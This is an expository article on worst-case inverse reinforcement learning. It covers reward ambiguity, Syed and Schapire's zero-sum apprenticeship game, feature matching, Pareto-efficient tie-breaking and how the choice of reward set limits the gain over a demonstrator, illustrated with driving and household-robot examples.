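# Worst-case inverse reinforcement learning and what its caution costs

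## Demonstrations, ambiguous rewards and zero-sum games

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, from the recorded behaviour of the person or machine pursuing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a high score. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its first formal treatment.

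Much of the practical interest comes from tasks that people can do but cannot write a reward function for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, the number of lane changes and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently specify the right weights for these factors, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

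Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and a learner that plans for the wrong one may do badly under the right one. A cautious learner can treat the unknown reward as the choice of an imagined adversary. After the learner picks a way of behaving, the adversary picks, from the rewards that remain possible, the one under which that behaviour scores worst.

### Policies, returns and features

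The usual model of a task that unfolds in steps is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the car is, where the other cars are), a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

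Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted return is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, so later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the average of this sum over all the trajectories it might produce. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) defines a mixed policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The learner draws one policy at time 0 and follows it for the whole run. The mixture's expected return is therefore the average of the policies' expected returns, weighted by their probabilities. When the reward is known, this average cannot exceed the expected return of the best policy in the mixture, so mixing is useful only when the reward is unknown.

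Most of the work on worst-case learning also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature φᵢ(s) is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the car is in the middle lane and 0 if it is not. The reward is then R(s) = w·φ(s), where the vector w holds one weight per feature, and the learner knows the features but not the weights. The expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π is the vector of feature expectations, written mu(π). The return now splits into two parts:

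```
return(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]
          = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·mu(π)
```

The second line uses only the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Everything about the policy and the environment sits in mu(π), and everything about what is desirable sits in w. A learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, mu_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over recorded trajectories, without knowing w at all. (The demonstrator is whoever the learner watches. Many papers write "expert", though nothing in this calculation requires expertise.)

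In an invented driving example, γ = 0.9 and there are two features. The first equals 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane, and the second equals 1 whenever it is too close to another car. A bold policy always holds the middle lane, sometimes crowds other cars, and has feature expectations (10, 2). A cautious policy has feature expectations (6, 0). Under weights (0.5, −0.5), the bold policy earns 5 − 1 = 4 and the cautious one earns 3. Under weights (0.2, −0.8), the bold policy earns 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and the cautious one earns 1.2. Both sets of weights reward the middle lane and penalise crowding, but they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

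Assuming that a reward is linear in its features restricts it less than it seems to, because every reward function on a finite process is linear if the list of features is long enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a vector with one entry per transition. The return is then the inner product of that vector with the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy makes each transition. The restriction comes from keeping the list short, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that features inevitably miss some of what the demonstrator cared about.

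### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single reward. More data of the same kind does not solve this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

The simplest case is a reward that is the same constant c in every state. Every policy then earns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may act exactly like one with a goal. They conclude that any algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misread some agents that do have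 goals.

Shifting and rescaling rewards create a milder ambiguity. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as a matter of notation, which seems right for predicting behaviour. Scale matters more when an adversary chooses the reward, because an adversary free to shrink all the weights towards zero can remove any gain the learner makes. Some rule therefore has to fix the scale. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this by adding the unknown reward to a known task reward. Doubling the unknown part then changes the trade-off between the two, and only a constant shift remains undetectable.

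The problem is more serious when two rewards express different goals and the demonstration happens to fit both. Amin and Singh draw a grid of squares with walls, in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's moves on this grid are the same in both cases. The difference shows only if someone moves the walls so that x is far away and y is near.

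Demonstrators often leave some states unvisited, and a recorded trajectory shows their choices only in the states along it. If the demonstrator is optimal, the data still put an upper bound on the reward in a reachable state it never enters, because a large enough reward there would have drawn it in. They give no lower bound, so a ditch that the demonstrator drove past may be mildly unpleasant or fatal. If the demonstrator may have been mistaken, the data don't give an upper bound either.

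Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that demonstrations under one set of dynamics, however many, leave rewards undetermined at states that no policy can reach. Demonstrations also leave potential shaping undetermined. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, then adds reward for moving to a state with a higher number and subtracts it for moving to a lower one. With suitable discounting, these changes cancel over a run, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. Neither ambiguity matters while the environment is unchanged, but if a wall comes down and an unreachable room becomes reachable, the learner has no evidence about the rewards there.

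How much the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the learner uses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that, under each of the standard assumptions about how rewards produce behaviour, the ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was inferred. They find no such guarantee for new environments. Their result also requires the assumption about behaviour to be correct, for example that the demonstrator is optimal, or optimal apart from random slips. They stress that such assumptions are never exactly correct for people.

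### Copying, and planning with an inferred reward

A learner can skip rewards by using behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrated pairs of states and actions by supervised learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward function, from which a policy can then be derived.

Cloning doesn't require inferring what the demonstrator wanted, which is an advantage given the difficulties described above, but it does poorly in situations the examples don't cover. The simplest imitator that Abbeel and Ng tested repeated the demonstrator's action in any state where it had seen one, and acted at random in all others. Highway traffic is never the same twice, so most of the states a driver meets there are new. Villin and colleagues add that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained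 on. A reward can in principle carry over when the dynamics change, for instance when the objects a robot handles become heavier or more slippery, because the learner can use it to plan again for the new conditions.

Planning is also risky, because a planner looks for the policy that scores highest under the reward it has, and an error in that reward can lead it to choose the wrong one. In the driving example, suppose the demonstrator is the cautious driver, with true weights (0.2, −0.8), and the learner settles on (0.5, −0.5). The learner will choose the bold policy, expecting to do better than the demonstrator by 1, but will actually do worse by 0.8.

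Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid guessing the reward. If a policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, then w·mu(π) = w·mu_E for every w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true w. Their algorithm searches for a policy that comes close to this match, and therefore close to the demonstrator's return. It often fails to recover the reward, but it doesn't need to for this purpose. However, the apprentice also copies the demonstrator's faults, such as tailgating. Syed and Schapire observe that it does almost as well as the demonstrator and "also almost as badly".

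### A game against the least favourable reward

Matching protects completely against a wrong guess about the weights but brings no improvement. Looking for a policy that is both protected and better requires a little game theory.

A zero-sum game has two players with exactly opposed interests: whatever one wins, the other loses. A tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a coin-matching game. Each player shows one side of a coin. If both show heads, Player 1 wins $2 from Player 2; if both show tails, Player 1 wins $4; if the coins differ, Player 1 pays $3. Player 1's winnings are:

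| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | +2 | −3 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −3 | +4 |

If Player 1 commits to either side and Player 2 knows it, Player 1 loses $3. If Player 1 instead shows heads with probability p, Player 1's average winnings are 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 against heads and −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p against tails. Raising p increases the first figure and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 7/12, where both are −1/12. Player 1 still loses about eight cents a round on average, but Player 2 cannot increase that average loss, even by knowing the probabilities in advance.

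By the same arithmetic, Player 2 can show heads with probability 7/12 and prevent Player 1 from averaging more than −1/12, which is also the average Player 1 can guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game where the players may randomise, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it (max min = min max). This is the minimax theorem, and it means that it makes no difference who has to announce a strategy first. Without randomisation, the two values can differ. Here Player 1 can guarantee only −3 with a fixed choice, while Player 2's best fixed choice still lets Player 1 win 2.

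Syed and Schapire treat apprenticeship as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixed policy π, and an adversary chooses a weight vector w from a reward set W, which contains the weights that the learner is not prepared to rule out. The payoff is the learner's margin over the demonstrator, w·mu(π) − w·mu_E. The adversary is a device for finding the reward under which a given policy looks worst, so the game does not assume that the world is hostile.

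The game value, v*, is the largest margin that the learner can guarantee whatever w the adversary picks, and a policy that achieves it is a worst-case policy. The payoff is linear in both the learner's mixing probabilities and w, so the minimax theorem applies if W is closed, bounded and convex (containing every weighted average of its members). W then contains at least one least favourable reward, under which no policy can exceed the demonstrator by more than v*. A worst-case policy is optimal for that reward, but other policies may tie with it under that reward and do worse under others in W.

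In the two-driver example, the cautious driver is the demonstrator and is not assumed to drive optimally. W contains the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (0.2, −0.8) and all blends of them. The bold policy has a margin of +1 at one end of W and −0.8 at the other. A mixture that drives boldly with probability p has margins of p and −0.8p, and the smaller of those is never above zero. So the worst-case policy is to drive exactly like the demonstrator, and v* = 0. If the two ends were equally likely, the bold policy's expected margin would be +0.1, which the worst-case learner gives up.

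Now suppose the road also allows a third policy, with feature expectations (8, 0), which spends more time in the middle lane and still avoids crowding. Its margins are +1 and +0.4, so the learner can now guarantee an improvement of 0.4 without finding out which weights are right.

The two approaches differ only in which policies are available, and in the first, caution produced only a copy of the demonstrator. What does a policy give up to be protected against every possible reward, and when can a policy with that protection outperform the demonstrator?

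## When a worst-case policy can beat its demonstrator

Feature matching limits the learner's return from above as well as from below. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, and they look for a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Any such policy satisfies

```
| w·mu(π) − w·mu_E |  ≤  ‖w‖ · ‖mu(π) − mu_E‖  ≤  ε
```

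The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. Since the left-hand side is an absolute value, the learner's return can't be more than ε below or above the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's theorem on performance gives only the lower limit, which is all that matters when the demonstrator is good. But the upper limit prevents the learner from improving on a bad demonstrator by more than ε, and a more accurate match makes that limit tighter.

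The same paper contains a way around the upper limit. Before mixing, the algorithm builds a list of policies such that, for every possible w, at least one is at most ε worse than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could look through the list and pick a policy that performs acceptably. With k features, the person needs to check at most k + 1 policies. The chosen policy may be much better than the demonstrator, but the improvement comes from the person's judgement, which is extra information about the reward.

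### The game value as the demonstrator's smallest suboptimality

In symbols, the value of the game that Syed and Schapire put in place of matching is

```
v* = max over policies π of  [ min over w in W of  w·(mu(π) − mu_E) ]
```

It is hard to see from this formula when v* will be positive, but it has a more useful form. For a fixed policy, the adversary gains nothing by blending rewards. The margin under a blend is the same blend of the separate margins, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The formula therefore gives the same v* if the adversary may choose from the convex hull of W, written conv(W), which contains every weighted average of the rewards in W. The minimax theorem then lets the maximum and the minimum change places:

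```
v* = min over w in conv(W) of  [ (max over π of w·mu(π)) − w·mu_E ]
```

In this version the learner moves second and knows w, so it picks the best policy for w. The bracket is then the demonstrator's suboptimality under w, which is the best possible return under w minus the demonstrator's return. The value v* is the smallest such suboptimality over all w in conv(W).

For any given reward, the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, so the gap can't be negative. Hence v* ≥ 0, which Syed and Schapire prove using the swap. They needed a proof because their learner mixes only deterministic policies, while the demonstrator may randomise at every step. This restriction doesn't affect the result, because some deterministic policy is optimal for any known reward.

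The formula also implies that, if W is closed and bounded, a gain is guaranteed (v* is positive) exactly when the demonstrator is suboptimal under every reward in conv(W). If the demonstrator is optimal under even one of these rewards, however implausible, v* is zero. Adding rewards to W can therefore never raise v*.

A demonstrator can be suboptimal under every reward in W and still be optimal under a blend of them, in which case no policy beats it in the worst case. Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations are (4, 3) and the only alternatives are (5, 1) and (2, 4). The first alternative beats the demonstrator by 1 if only the first feature matters, and the second does if only the second feature matters. With equal weights, however, the demonstrator earns 3.5 and each alternative earns 3, so v* = 0 even if W contains only the two extreme rewards. Mixing the alternatives doesn't change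 this. A mixture that puts probability p on the first has margins over the demonstrator of 3p − 2 and 1 − 3p under the two extreme rewards. These add up to −1, so at least one is always negative.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, study the same game with costs in place of rewards. If the demonstrator is optimal for the true cost, the game value is zero, and the adversary's best choices are exactly the costs in its set for which the demonstrator is optimal. Solving the game in this case therefore also solves the inverse problem, in that it finds every cost in the set that could explain the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which of them is the true one.

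### Which reward sets leave room for a gain

A natural way to express ignorance about the weights is to let W contain every vector of length at most 1. This ball includes w = 0, under which all policies tie, so v* = 0. Keeping only the vectors of length exactly 1 still gives v* = 0, because two opposite vectors average to zero and so the convex hull of W contains w = 0.

When the weight vector can be anywhere in the unit ball, no policy can beat the demonstrator in the worst case. If a policy's feature expectations differ from the demonstrator's by a vector d, the adversary can choose the unit weight vector opposite to d, which makes the margin −‖d‖. Only a policy with d = 0 avoids a loss. The learner therefore minimises the distance to mu_E, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. Feature matching is thus the best worst-case strategy for a learner that knows nothing about the direction of w.

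Another natural choice is the feasible set, the rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. No policy beats the demonstrator under any of these rewards, so again v* = 0. This result comes from assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, rather than from the learner's caution. The argument fails in a different environment, where the demonstrator's old policy may no longer be optimal.

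Syed and Schapire use a set that does allow a gain. Their W contains the weight vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. The sum condition excludes w = 0, and nonnegativity prevents blends from cancelling out to zero. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the demonstrator, so the worst-case margin is the smallest of the margins on the separate features. Therefore v* is positive exactly when some mixed policy has a higher expected total of every feature than the demonstrator has.

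### What the known signs are worth

Because the weights are assumed to be nonnegative, the learner knows that more of a feature never makes a state worse, other things being equal. A designer who wants to use a count of crashes therefore has to enter it with a minus sign. The assumption doesn't tell the learner how much each feature matters relative to the others.

A hypothetical household robot shows how much the signs contribute. Its two features are how much it waters the plants and how many papers it clears from a desk. The robot can copy the demonstrator, follow policy A or policy B, or mix these.

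| Policy | Watering | Papers cleared | Margins over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| A | 6 | 2 | +2, −1 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −1, +3 |
| A with probability 4/7, otherwise B | 4.71 | 3.71 | +5/7, +5/7 |
| A with probability 3/4, otherwise B | 5.25 | 3 | +1.25, 0 |

Suppose the owner wants more of both. Neither A nor B is safe alone, because A loses if only the papers matter and B loses if only the watering does. A mixture that follows A with probability p has a margin of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on watering and −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p on papers. Both margins are nonnegative when p is between 1/3 and 3/4. The smaller margin is largest at p = 4/7, where both equal 5/7. The robot can therefore guarantee a gain of 5/7 whatever the owner's trade-off between plants and papers.

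The suboptimality formula gives the same value. The demonstrator is suboptimal by 2 if only watering matters and by 3 if only papers matter, and it is least suboptimal at the weights (4/7, 3/7). Under those weights the demonstrator earns 25/7, while A and B both earn 30/7, so the gap is 5/7. Policy A earns the same as the worst-case mixture under these least favourable weights, but A alone isn't safe.

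A real learner has to estimate mu_E from recorded runs, which lowers Syed and Schapire's guarantee from v* to v* − ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, two features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, exact planning and 95 percent confidence, about 15,500 runs are enough by their formula to reduce ε to 5/7, where the guarantee only just reaches the demonstrator's level. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice. But when demonstrations are scarce, ε can exceed a small positive v*, and the policy is then no longer guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator.

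Changing a feature's units can also change the worst-case policy, as Syed (2010) shows in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*. Syed asks whether an apprentice driver would go faster if the speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. In the household example, doubling the scale of the watering feature changes A's margins to +4 and −1 and B's to −2 and +3. The worst-case mixture then follows A with probability 1/2 instead of 4/7, so the plants get less of the extra water. Rescaling doesn't affect whether v* is positive, because a policy with more of every feature has more of it in any units.

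The guarantee depends on the assumed signs of the weights being correct. If the owner keeps desert plants and cares only that the robot waters them less, the true weights are (−1, 0). The mixture that was guaranteed to gain 5/7 then loses 5/7, whereas a copy of the demonstrator would lose nothing.

A designer who doesn't know a feature's sign can add a negated copy of it. Syed and Schapire remark that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and makes their algorithm mimic the demonstrator, just as feature matching does. Equal weights on a feature and its negated copy cancel, so W again contains the zero reward. In the household example, a policy that follows A with probability a, B with probability b and the demonstrator otherwise has margins of 2a − b and 3b − a. With both signs unknown, both margins have to be zero, which happens only if a = b = 0, so the only safe choice is the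 demonstrator's own (4, 3).

Syed proves a more precise version for individual features. If the list contains both a feature and its negated copy, every worst-case policy matches the demonstrator exactly on that feature. A policy with more of the feature than the demonstrator would have less of the negated copy, and the adversary would put all the weight on that copy. The margin would then be negative, but the learner can always guarantee at least zero. The same argument rules out a policy with less of the feature.

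He also describes the two extremes. If there is only one feature and its sign is known, the learner knows the reward up to scale and can plan without a demonstrator. If the feature list has a separate feature for every state and a negated copy of each, it can express any reward function up to scale, and the learner has to mimic the demonstrator.

### Gains that the game value does not show

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the robot knows that its owner likes having the plants watered but not whether the owner likes having the desk cleared. By Syed's theorem, it must clear exactly as many papers as the demonstrator did. The adversary can put all the weight on papers, where the margin is zero, so v* = 0.

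The robot can still improve on the demonstrator. Policy A clears fewer papers than the demonstrator and policy B clears more, but if the robot follows A with probability 3/4 and B otherwise, it clears 3 on average, the same as the demonstrator. Its watering averages 5.25, compared with the demonstrator's 4, so its margin is 1.25 times the weight on watering. This margin is never negative, and it is zero only when watering has no weight. The robot is therefore not guaranteed a gain, but it gains under almost every reward in W.

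Here v* = 0 only because conv(W) contains the zero reward. Under every other reward in conv(W), A or B beats the demonstrator. The robot can't safely choose between them, because A is better if the owner wants the papers left alone and B is better if the owner wants them cleared. So v* can be 0 even when the demonstrator is suboptimal under every reward in conv(W) for which policies differ in value.

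When v* = 0, the worst-case policies are exactly those that do at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in W. Copying the demonstrator is always one of them, and the mixture with 3/4 on A is another. An algorithm that ranks policies only by their worst case ranks these two equally and may return either.

Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics for planning against the worst case when data are uncertain, has the same problem. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, argue that its standard methods can return needlessly poor solutions, and they borrow the idea of Pareto efficiency from economics as a remedy. A worst-case solution is Pareto efficient if no other solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The demonstrator's policy in the last example is not Pareto efficient, because the mixture with 3/4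 on A is never worse and often better.

*Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the possible gain with a logistics company choosing five hub sites. Every choice earns 25 in the worst case. Two of the sites may turn out to be more profitable than the others, and a choice that includes both earns up to 30. A method that considers only the worst case may leave them out, because it ranks all the choices equally.

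They also prove that a second maximisation is enough to find an efficient solution. The planner takes all the worst-case solutions, picks one scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set (away from its edges), and keeps the solution that does best in that scenario. For the learner, the scenarios are the weight vectors in conv(W). An interior weight vector can be written as a blend that includes a positive share of any given reward in the set. So if one policy is never worse than another and is better under some reward, it is also better under the interior reward, and the second maximisation ranks it higher.

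When only the sign of the papers is unknown, conv(W) is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its centre is (1/3, 0). At the centre, the demonstrator has a margin of 0, and the mixture with 3/4 on A has a margin of about 0.42, the highest of any worst-case policy. The two would tie at the corner (0, 1), so the scenario has to come from the interior.

The interior reward is in effect a guess about what the owner wants, and it influences which policy the learner picks when several are efficient. But a bad guess can't make the learner do worse than the demonstrator under any reward in W, because every candidate policy has already passed the worst-case test.

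The second maximisation also tests whether any policy can do better than the demonstrator under one reward in W without doing worse under another. None can if v* = 0 and no worst-case policy beats the demonstrator at an interior reward. This is the case for both the ball and the feasible set. On the ball, every worst-case policy matches the demonstrator exactly, and in the feasible set the demonstrator is already optimal under every reward.

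### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared their game with feature matching in a small simulator of a car driving through random traffic on a three-lane highway. They used three features, all with known signs. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. The collision feature is 1/2 unless the car is touching another car, and the off-road feature is 1/2 unless the car is on the grass. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third run of the game had no demonstrator and maximised the worst-case return itself.

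| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator and feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator and feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both demonstrators, faults included, while the game produced a better driver each time. The bad demonstrator does worse than the game's policy on all three features, so v* is positive and the theory guarantees an improvement. The fast demonstrator already drives at top speed, which no policy can exceed, and the adversary may put all the weight on speed, so v* = 0. A perfect copy with 1.1 collisions per second would also have been a worst-case policy, so the guarantee doesn't explain the drop to 0.5. That drop depended on the algorithm settling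 on one of the better policies among those that tied.

The run without a demonstrator ended with the same figures as the run with the bad demonstrator, so watching the bad driver added nothing visible to the result. The gains came from the features, which already encoded that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that when v* is positive their policy "to some extent ignores the expert" and uses this prior knowledge instead.

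The fast demonstrator changed the result, though not clearly for the better. The learner drove fast and had 0.5 collisions per second when it was given the demonstration, compared with medium speed and no collisions when it wasn't. Syed explains that a slower learner would have done worse than the demonstrator if only speed mattered. The demonstration therefore set a minimum speed, and driving that fast led to some collisions. Someone who cares much more about avoiding collisions than about speed would prefer the driver that never saw a demonstration.

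Demonstrations enter this game only through mu_E, the standard the learner has to meet. They don't rule out any reward in W, so the learner can't learn from them what matters. In theory, if the designer had added negated copies of all three features, the game would have reproduced the fast demonstrator's 1.1 collisions per second. By that reasoning, the whole improvement over the demonstrator came from the signs the designer gave the features. The experiment also used favourable conditions, with a toy simulator and three well-chosen features, and didn't test what happens when a sign is wrong.

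Syed later ran a test in which ties mattered in every case. He designed three demonstrators, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, so that v* = 0 for all of them. He then compared two algorithms with the same worst-case guarantee, the original one based on multiplicative weights and a newer one based on linear programming. When all the weight was on the demonstrator's best feature, both algorithms equalled the demonstrator and neither beat it. He also averaged the returns over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors:

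| Demonstrator's best feature | Demonstrator | Linear programming | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The maximum feature totals were 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others, so weights drawn uniformly from those that sum to 1 could not have produced averages above about 6.7. The random weights were presumably on a larger scale, and only comparisons within each row are informative. Both algorithms beat all three demonstrators on average, although the game value did not guarantee any improvement. Multiplicative weights improved on each demonstrator by considerably more than the other algorithm did.

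Syed tentatively suggests that the difference comes from how the algorithms break ties. Under certain conditions, multiplicative weights converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, which maximises the smallest feature margin, then the second smallest, and so on. Such a policy is also Pareto efficient, because any policy that was better on some margin and worse on none would rank above it. The linear program maximises only the smallest margin. A designer who wants the extra gains can add the second maximisation to either algorithm, so that the gains don't depend on which of the tied policies the solver returns.

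## Choosing which rewards the adversary may use

A worst-case policy protects the learner only against the rewards in W. Adding a reward to W can lower the game value v* but never raise it, so a designer who wants to improve on the demonstrator has a reason to keep W small. But a smaller set is more likely to leave out the true reward, and then the learner has no guarantee. The designer can narrow W using the demonstrations, prior knowledge about the weights, or both.

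### Inequalities known in advance

The most direct way to specify W is to list linear inequalities of the form c·w ≥ b, where the designer supplies the vector c and the number b. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* that a designer can also learn such an inequality by observing that some policy earns more or less than a threshold. For example, if policy π earns at least 5, then w·mu(π) ≥ 5. Syed and Schapire's sign conditions also have this form.

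A true inequality raises v* only if it excludes every least favourable reward. In the household example, policy A has margins over the demonstrator of +2 on watering and −1 on papers, policy B has −1 and +3, and the robot can guarantee a gain of v* = 5/7 by mixing them. If the owner adds that watering matters at least as much as the papers, this excludes half of W, but v* is still 5/7 because the least favourable weights, (4/7, 3/7), satisfy the new inequality. If the owner says instead that watering matters at least twice as much, this excludes those weights. Policy A alone then guarantees a gain of 1, its margin at the worst remaining weights, (2/3, 1/3).

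The second statement is also riskier. If the owner cares only about the papers, policy A loses 1, whereas the earlier mixture gains 5/7.

### Rewards that fit a model of behaviour

When the owner can't supply inequalities, the demonstrations can, but only with the help of a model of behaviour, which is an assumption about how a reward produces actions. The feasible set then contains every reward that would have produced the observed behaviour under that model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out this set for three common models. If the demonstrator visits every state and the learner knows its policy π_E exactly, the feasible rewards all have the form

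```
r(s,a) = V(s) − γ · (average of V over the next state) + g(s,a)
```

V assigns an arbitrary number to each state, which is the potential-shaping ambiguity again. The last term, g, is never positive. It measures how far action a falls short of V(s), which is the value of state s under the model. In the soft-optimal model that value includes a bonus for randomness, so even the best action can fall short of it. The form of g depends on the model:

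| Model | What the demonstrator does | g(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes only the best actions | 0 for actions it takes, any number up to 0 for the others |
| Soft-optimal | Maximises its return plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices | λ log π_E(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the return from that action followed by optimal behaviour | β log of π_E(a given s) divided by the probability of the likeliest action |

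In a simple case with one state and two actions, a demonstrator goes left two times in three. Under the optimal model, both actions must be equally good, since the demonstrator takes both. Under either noisy model, with λ or β equal to 1, going left must be better by log 2, or about 0.69. If the demonstrator always goes left, the optimal model admits every reward under which left is at least as good as right. Neither noisy model can fit this behaviour, because each gives every action a nonzero probability.

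The choice of model also determines whether the learner can beat the demonstrator in the same environment. v* is zero under the optimal model. Under the noisy models, V adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the margin between any two policies is the same under every feasible reward. The learner can therefore plan for any feasible reward, and v* equals the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal. In the example, a learner that always goes left gains 0.69 on a third of the steps, or about 2.3 in total with a discount factor of 0.9.

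All of that gain depends on treating the rarer action as a mistake. If the demonstrator likes variety, or knows something about going right that the features leave out, the gain may not exist. Getting the noise level wrong matters less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a wrong λ or β doesn't affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. The learner would still choose the same policy, though the estimated size of the gain would be wrong.

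### Demonstrators within epsilon of optimal

Huang and colleagues use a looser assumption, which is that the demonstrator's return under the true reward is at most ε below the best possible return. Their set is

```
W_ε = { w in [−1,1]^k :  w·mu_E ≥ w·mu(π) − ε  for every policy π }
```

There are infinitely many policies, including the random ones, so nobody can check these inequalities one by one. A single run of an ordinary planner is enough to test any given weight vector w′:

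1. Find the best policy for w′ and its feature expectations, mu′.
2. Compare its return, w′·mu′, with the demonstrator's return plus ε, which is w′·mu_E + ε.
3. If w′·mu′ is no larger, accept w′. The best policy beats the demonstrator by at most ε, so every other policy does too.
4. If it is larger, reject w′ and output the inequality w·(mu_E − mu′) + ε ≥ 0. Every reward in the set satisfies this inequality and w′ doesn't.

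This procedure is called a separation oracle because its output separates the rejected reward from the set. In the household example, suppose ε = 1 and we test the weights (0, 1), under which only papers matter. The best policy, B, earns 6 and the demonstrator earns 3. Since 6 is more than 3 + 1, the test rejects these weights and returns the inequality w₁ − 3w₂ + 1 ≥ 0. If the weights sum to 1, this inequality requires a weight of at least 1/2 on watering, which rules out half of the possible weights.

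A larger ε admits more rewards, so the worst case for any fixed policy can only stay the same or get worse. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with two routes. The top route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under a second, and the bottom route earns 90 under both. The demonstrator takes the top route. Under the second reward that choice falls short by 20, so the second reward enters the set once ε reaches 20. Blends of the two rewards enter earlier:

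| ε | Largest share of the second reward | Worst return, top route | Worst return, bottom route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 70 | 90 |

Huang and colleagues set ε to 25 and choose the bottom route because they maximise the worst-case return rather than the margin over the demonstrator. With blends included, any ε above zero leads to the same choice. That choice earns the learner 10 less if the first reward is the true one.

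In the environment of the demonstrations, a smaller ε shrinks W but can't raise v*, the margin by which the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. This game value is the demonstrator's smallest suboptimality over conv(W), and the test removes only rewards under which the demonstrator's suboptimality exceeds ε. Assuming that this suboptimality is at most ε also caps any gain over the demonstrator at ε.

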